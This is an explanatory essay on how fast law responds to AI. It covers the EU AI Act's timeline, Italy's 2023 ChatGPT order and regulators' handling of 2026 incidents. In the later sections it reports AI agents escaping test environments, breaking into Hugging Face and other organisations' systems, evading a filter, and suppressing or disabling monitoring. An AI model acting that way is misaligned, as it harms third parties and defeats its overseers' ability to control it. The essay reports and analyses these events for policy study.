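The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, sets safety requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The Act is a good test of whether law can keep up with AI because its rules take years to apply. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 but could not enforce the duties on model makers until August 2026, and some high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028.

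### The pacing problem

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to control while few people depend on it, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so much a part of the economy that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). For example, nobody in 1905 could have predicted that cars would cause smog in Los Angeles, and when a chemist traced the smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, millions of people already drove to work.

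*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives two reasons for the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology. The first is that legislators write laws as if technology and science will stand still. In a 1990 air pollution law, for example, the US Congress set deadlines for cities according to how far they exceeded the existing ozone limit, although the law also required regulators to review that limit regularly. When the regulators changed the limit in 1997, the deadlines no longer made sense. The second reason is that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower.

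The record since 1980 is better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have greatly reduced pollution, although they put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Regulators understood how exhaust caused damage even when the engines were new, and the environment withstood the pollution long enough for them to catch up. Nuclear power and aviation have also become very safe in most countries, partly because a small number of competent organisations run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

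According to the article, more trouble is likely from technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". Advanced AI partly fits that description, because a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never tested. But it also resembles nuclear power, because only a few companies train the largest models and regulators know who they are.

### Four kinds of delay

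The time that law takes to respond to a danger has four parts:

- Noticing lasts from the first usable warning until lawmakers respond. A warning is usable if it is specific enough for somebody to write a rule about it.
- Enacting lasts until the law enters into force.
- Applying is the grace period before anyone has to comply.
- Enforcing is the further wait until an authority can make people comply.

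A law is certain to arrive in time only if these four periods add up to less than the interval between the usable warning and irreversible harm. Suppose a factory starts leaking a chemical that will permanently poison a lake in 36 months. Officials take six months to notice, the legislature takes 18 to pass a law, the factory gets 12 to comply, and inspectors need another six before they can act. That totals 42 months, which is too late to save the lake. A five-month grace period would have cut the total to 35 months, which is soon enough even with a slow legislature.

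The calculation is too pessimistic if companies comply before anyone can force them. It also matters less for repairable harm, because a late law can still prevent more of it.

### From proposal to enforcement

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its purpose. It classed a program that screened job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not a spam filter. That approach did not fit a model that could do both jobs and thousands of others. National governments had started discussing general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the text they agreed on in December left the details for later. The European Parliament added duties for makers of these models to its version in June 2023. Parliament and the governments settled the final rules in December 2023.

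The dates from 2024 onwards in this table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 588 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on model makers | 784 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 |
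| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 1,383 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on model makers apply | 1,564 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 1,929 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 2,416 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply | 2,660 |

The rules for general-purpose models took less time than the Act as a whole, because lawmakers added them late. If ChatGPT's release was the usable warning and the Parliament's vote was the response, lawmakers took 196 days to notice the problem and another 414 to enact the rules. Model makers then had 366 days to prepare, and another 365 passed before the Commission could penalise them. The total is 1,341 days, or about three years and eight months.

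As far as anyone knows, no AI model caused large-scale, irreversible harm in that time, so the Act was not too late in that sense. But the length of the delay depends on which event counts as the warning. Counting from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 in 2020 would add more than two years. If the first usable warning was instead the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the EU acted early, since its duties on model makers had already applied for about a year.

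During the last of the four stages, companies had duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The Act postponed the power to fine model makers by a year, and Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's investigative powers did not fully apply either. During that year, the Commission's AI Office discussed risks with the companies in "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission planned to continue these after August 2026 and use its formal powers only where the dialogues were not enough. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' breaches, and in December it was still assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

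### What makers of the largest models must do

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security, and that harm could spread through the many products built on them.

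A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. That standard rises as the technology improves, but it is hard to apply to a new model, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sanders and Casar chose the same figure for their pause. The European Commission has estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros.

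A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has four further duties, which Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists:

- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
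- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- It must monitor, report and address serious incidents.
- It must protect the model adequately against cyberattacks.

The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Commission can intervene later by demanding access to the model, ordering the developer to reduce a risk, or having the model withdrawn from the market, although withdrawal would not recall weights that the developer had already published. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

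The Act's recitals acknowledge that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the duty to report incidents is the Act's main response to it. But a company can report only what it knows. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

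The Act may also apply too late in a model's life. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested one possible answer, that an escape may show the company failed to assess risk properly during its internal research. If that argument fails, a developer could lose control of a dangerous model before the Act's duties applied to it.

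### Changing the rules without a new law

The EU usually needs years to amend a law, so the Act gives the Commission several ways to respond faster.

The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a rule made under powers the legislature has given it. The Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. In California, the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the state's threshold. The Commission may still be slow to use its power. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, although better algorithms had allowed developers to get more from each operation.

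The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers evidence such as test results and the number of users. This could close the distillation loophole, because the Commission could designate a small model that had learned from a large one's answers, but someone would first have to notice that the small model was unusually capable.

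The Act leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which independent experts write after consulting companies and other groups. According to EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer can rely on a code to show that it complies with the Act until an official technical standard exists. A developer that refuses to do so must show compliance in another adequate way. Most of the relevant companies signed the first code, but Meta declined.

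Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can amend a statute, but the first code was late. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Guidelines on which companies and models the duties covered followed on 18 July, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that waited for both documents would have had 15 days to prepare.

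Codes may also be too weak. In Marchant and colleagues' book, Brian Rappert found that codes of conduct for scientists had tended to record existing practice rather than change it. The EU's code carries a similar risk because the companies know the most about their models and benefit from easy requirements. A defender can reply that scientists could ignore their codes, whereas a model maker that rejects the EU's code must still comply with the Act.

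### The postponement of 2026

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law delayed duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The law also moved duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028.

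The EU gave two reasons for the delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, for example, but a company that sells hiring software needs a standard to know how accurate its product must be and how to prove that it is. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. Legislators made those dates fixed instead, so late standards will not automatically delay the duties again.

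The real delay will be longer for some systems. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after those duties begin, while a competitor that goes on sale in January 2028 must comply. Public authorities must make older systems comply by August 2030, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline, and the Omnibus gave them 16 more months.

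The EU can also act quickly. The Commission proposed the same amending law in November 2025, and it was in force about eight months later. Legislators added a ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The harm was already familiar, and a ban did not need a technical standard. Rules for hiring software or large models require legislators to agree on much harder questions.

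### Nine doublings

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. By one of METR's estimates, this length has doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

At that rate, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double about 9.3 times (1,929 ÷ 207) in the 1,929 days between the Commission's proposal and its enforcement powers, an increase of about 640 times. If AI systems could complete one-minute tasks at the start, they could complete tasks of more than ten hours by the end.

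The figure shows that the Commission was enforcing its rules against systems very different from those it knew when it drafted the proposal. A law that listed what AI could do in 2021 would have been badly out of date, but the figure does not show that the Act itself was obsolete. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally to a system that works for ten hours and one that works for a minute, and legislators revised the proposal several times before passing it.

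It also does not show that AI became 640 times more dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly in software and similar fields, and the ability to write longer programs may be weak evidence of the ability to help make a weapon. The number also depends heavily on the growth rate. Progress has been faster in recent years, and with a doubling time of 120 days the same period would contain 16 doublings. Even if a law took only two years from proposal to enforcement, more than three doublings would occur in that time at METR's slower rate, so a large number does not prove that legislators wasted time.

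A more useful measure is the number of doublings between a warning and irreversible harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a system able to do a day's work is a usable warning, and that one able to do a month's work (20 working days) could cause a catastrophe. Task length would have to grow twentyfold, which takes about 4.3 doublings. Lawmakers would have almost 900 days if it doubled every 207 days, and about 520 if it doubled every 120.

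The 1,341 days that the EU took after ChatGPT's release would be too long at either rate. If legislators worked as fast as they did on the Omnibus, which took 250 days, they would have about 650 days left for the other three stages at the slower rate and 270 at the faster one. A one-year grace period would fit only at the slower rate. Nobody knows how much time would really pass between warning and harm, and there may be no clear warning at all.

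### Did the delay do any good?

If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within 18 months, it would have finished shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act would have contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. The delay gave legislators time to see what they had missed, but they could also have passed the Act early and amended it after ChatGPT. The Omnibus shows that an amendment can take less than a year, although postponing duties is easier to agree on than creating them.

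Early rules can also do lasting damage if legislators misunderstand the problem. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. They later found traces of possible carcinogens in much of the food supply. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that the law did not allow this, and Congress did not relax the rule for pesticides until 1996. The AI Act reduces this danger for its compute threshold by letting the Commission change it through delegated acts, but the Commission cannot rewrite the rest of the law this way.

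Lobbying is another explanation for the delay. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for the most general models with self-regulation, after European developers had warned that strict rules would hold them back. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining duties. The Omnibus gave companies much of what they wanted on high-risk AI, but it did not postpone the duties on model makers. Lobbying does not fully explain the postponement, because the missing standards were also a problem.

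Political pressure can also affect how lawmakers read uncertain evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe. Officials face pressure to accept the more optimistic estimates, and overfishing follows. Legislators regulating AI face a similar temptation when experts disagree about how soon systems will become dangerous, because a company can show what a rule would cost next year while the rule's benefits remain speculative.

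Other laws also regulate AI while an AI law is delayed. An employer whose hiring program rejected women in 2023 could not escape EU equality law by blaming the software. EU data protection law already limited fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and product liability law lets some victims claim damages. On the first day of the new ban on sexual deepfakes, the Commission used an older law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

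These general laws work best when the harm is familiar and there is an identifiable victim or company. They did not require a developer to find out before release whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act's duties on the largest models were the EU's first general attempt to require this kind of assessment. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

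## How fast authorities acted: Italy's ChatGPT order and the 2026 agent breaches

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, ten days after a leak from ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the chatbot offline in Italy. In July 2026 hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. By early December no public authority appeared to have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests. Officials had to rely on existing law both times. That law let Italy stop a public service that misused personal data, but it gave no authority a similar power over dangerous tests inside a laboratory.

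### Ten days in Italy

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, already enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, so the Garante didn't need a new statute or a judge's permission to act.

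It could also skip its usual procedure, because its president may act alone in an emergency, as he did on 30 March. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the full board of four had to confirm the order within a month or it would lapse. The board confirmed it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023 [9874702]* (2023).

The leak prompted the order, but the Garante also had other objections. It thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, and had not told people it was doing so. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond. It blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual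 Observatory.

On 11 April the Garante told OpenAI that, to have the order suspended, it had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI could add a proper age-verification system later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

The Garante could act quickly partly because anyone could use ChatGPT. Its staff did not need to ask for OpenAI's internal records to see that the website had no age check. OpenAI also had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante did not have to wait for another country's authority to take the lead. OpenAI could comply within hours by blocking Italian internet addresses.

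### What the Garante could not reach

The Garante was even quicker with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and whether they stored it in China, according to datenschutz notizen. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced an immediate block on 30 January, the day the reply arrived. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025 [10098477]* (2025) made the block definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order had been provisional.

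A regulator can issue an order quickly without getting a quick result. OpenAI complied because it wanted to keep its Italian customers. A company with no staff or assets in Italy can ignore the Garante unless app stores and internet providers help enforce a block. DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download, so the Garante's block on its service did not stop Italians from running the model on their home computers.

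The ChatGPT order had similar limits. The Garante objected to the way OpenAI had trained its models, but blocking Italian users did not undo the training. OpenAI could keep training new models and selling them in other countries. If OpenAI had been privately testing a model's ability to hack without using Italians' personal data, the Garante would have had no power to intervene, however dangerous the model was.

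### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante was much slower to punish OpenAI than to stop it. On 2 November 2024, 583 days after the emergency order, it fined the company €15 million and told it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the emergency order.

OpenAI listed ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only one, according to ADVANT Nctm. PPC Land stressed that the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI and did not find the company innocent. When a company operates across the EU, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment in March 2023, but it moved its European business to an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, before the Garante reached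 its decision.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". But Article 66 of the GDPR still lets an authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country has the lead. Italy could therefore probably still block a chatbot within days, but it might have to leave any fine to Ireland.

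### The months after the Hugging Face breach

This table counts the days from 11 July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and announces this the next day | 9 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests | 19 |
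| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood publish reports on the attack | 46 |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused some training and testing | 51 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | 62 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause after another agent evades its controls | 76 |
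| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 80 |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation; California subpoenas OpenAI | 81 |
| 14 October | The EU reveals that it has requested information; the FTC demands documents | 95 |
| 26 October | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 107 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |
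| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans formal proceedings | 146 |

In 2023 the Garante issued its ChatGPT order by the tenth day of the case. On the tenth day of the 2026 case, the public was only just learning whose agents had carried out the attack, and the first legal demand known to be compulsory, California's subpoena, came 71 days later.

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the breach did not prompt everything in the table. The FTC's later demands did cover the breaches. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) describes two document requests of more than 50 pages each about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC had taken no formal action against either company by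 early November.

The European Commission first relied on documents the companies had volunteered. It sent its own requests after deciding those documents were not enough, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

Legislators responded too. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, and California returned to the idea of outside audits. But by early December there was no sign of a new federal law, criminal charge, court ruling or settlement over the attack.

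California's lawsuit is the most forceful response so far, but the fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 of OpenAI's admitted losses of control as one violation each by both entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading safety claim. The court-ordered changes California wants probably matter more than the fines.

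California and the FTC are both treating the breaches as company conduct. The California Attorney General dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said logs showed that the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If they are right, there is no liability gap here for AI personhood to fill.

### Nearly three months to tell Australia

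OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government for nearly three months, so officials could not respond during that time.

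Some of that delay may have come from OpenAI failing to notice what its models had done, and some from OpenAI failing to report it. A strict reporting deadline would fix only the second problem, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovery. It also requires them to report to the state, not to the victim.

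Data breach laws do not fit this situation well either. They generally make the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, because legislators expected the intruder to be a criminal who would be unlikely to report it. In the Medicare case, that would put the duty on an Australian agency that did not know about the intrusion. A law written for AI agents could instead require the developer to tell the victim directly.

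If somebody had noticed the Australian access in June and reported it at once, OpenAI and the authorities might have had a few weeks to prevent the Hugging Face attack. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

### The export order against Claude Fable 5

A month before the attack, the US government had shown that it could cut off public access to an AI model within hours. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could not check every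 user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everybody.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon and other companies had warned them that someone could use one to misuse the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

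The government's legal argument was weak in places. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. Fable's users also never receive the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "exports" anything by answering their questions. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but no ruling has come to light.

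Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the government's best case, that if a model might help foreign hackers, officials should stop access first and argue about the details later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* replies that export control was "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models and ruled out compulsory licences. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

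The Garante's procedure was better in this respect. It also let one official act alone, but he had to give reasons, his colleagues had to confirm the order within a month, and OpenAI received a list of conditions for restoring its service. Anthropic received a letter that did not explain the security concern in any detail. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado wants Congress to settle who may order such a shutdown.

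### Who could have ordered OpenAI to stop testing?

Several authorities had powers that might have applied in July, but none of them fitted well.

| Authority | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreign nationals use a model | American staff could continue the tests |
| FTC | Ask a federal court to halt an unfair or deceptive practice | It must first persuade a judge |
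| California's Attorney General | Ask a state court for an injunction | It must first persuade a judge |
| US prosecutors | Charge a person or company with unauthorised access | They must usually prove intent |
| European Commission | From 2 August, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market | The experimental models were not on the market |
| European data protection authorities | Limit the use of personal data | A hacking test may not use any |

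The Commerce Department could have caused the most disruption at short notice. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and giving them a model's weights probably counts as an export. A letter like Anthropic's could therefore have removed part of OpenAI's research staff from a project overnight. But it would have been a poor way to make the tests safer, because the remaining staff could have continued in the same flawed environment with fewer people watching.

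A court order would have suited the problem better. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two if someone shows that serious harm is about to happen. But an authority needs evidence to show that, and OpenAI held nearly all of it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, officials had no public evidence of who was responsible. By the time OpenAI identified its agents as responsible, the attack had been over for a week, so a judge would have had to decide whether the next test was likely to go wrong too. Four months later, California was still complaining that OpenAI had not provided enough information about the incidents.

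A statute could let an official halt a company's tests for, say, 14 days after a serious escape, with a hearing before a judge in the first week. The burden would be on the company to show that its next test was safe. This would be much quicker than a lawsuit, but officials could halt safe research by mistake, so the law would need to define a serious escape narrowly.

### Did the companies stop because of the law?

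No authority is known to have ordered the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after the breaches. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. According to California's complaint, its agents had also broken into its internal systems and gained administrator-level access, so further tests could have put its own business at risk. The law may have had some influence, since the EU could fine model makers from 2 August and any company in OpenAI's position would expect lawsuits. But these were threats of later punishment, and the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when.

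In June, by contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, even though it thought the government was wrong about the model. The order was clear, and breaking American export rules can be a crime with a sentence of up to 20 years.

A company can start a voluntary pause the same day, without proving anything to a judge, but it also decides when to resume. In August OpenAI paused the training meant to prepare its latest models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it needed no outside body's approval to do so.

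The White House accord of 29 September did not change this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and create a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as an agreement.

The accord could still have some legal effect. The FTC has often sued companies for breaking their own published privacy policies, on the ground that a false promise deceives customers. If one of the six companies told customers it was following the accord but had never appointed an auditor, the FTC could bring a similar case. California's suit against OpenAI already relies partly on this idea. However, a company can protect itself by promising less.

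A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has since told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. That could shorten delays like the one in Australia, but it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for not reporting.

### Learning from accidents

Disasters have often led to better laws. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test. Officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one in June 1938. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

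People who expect AI law to develop in the same way can point to 2026. The Hugging Face attack seems to have done limited damage. The company said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Yet within five months the attack had contributed to investigations on two continents and a major lawsuit. Congress also has several AI bills ready, as it had a drug bill in 1937, so it will not have to start from nothing if a worse incident happens.

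But officials do not always understand the first accident. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The US aviation regulator had the power to ground the aircraft immediately, but instead it told pilots how to deal with the fault. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed another 157 people, and the regulator grounded the aircraft three days later.

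California's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees of the company who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They may be wrong about the timing, and California has an obvious reason to quote them because it is suing OpenAI. But if the loss of control would be irreversible, a law passed afterwards would be too late.

Both views can be correct about different accidents. Small breaches help lawmakers if people notice them and if they resemble the disasters that come later. Breaches may be getting harder to notice. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A more capable system might escape without leaving any warning that a legislature could learn from.

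This is a strong argument for creating emergency powers before a disaster. Italy could act in ten days because the GDPR had been in force for almost five years. Of the four parts of legal delay, a standing power removes the wait for a law to be enacted and applied, and much of the wait for enforcement. It does not help officials notice the problem, so it would have to come with a duty to report escapes quickly and inspectors who could check a laboratory's own records.

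Opponents reasonably worry about giving officials so much power. The Fable 5 order took a widely used product away from everyone for 18 days over a danger its maker considered minor, and the government never published its evidence. A power to stop private research would be easier to abuse, because the public would not notice a project had disappeared. Short time limits and a quick hearing would reduce that risk, but the judge would often have to decide before anyone fully understood what the system had done.
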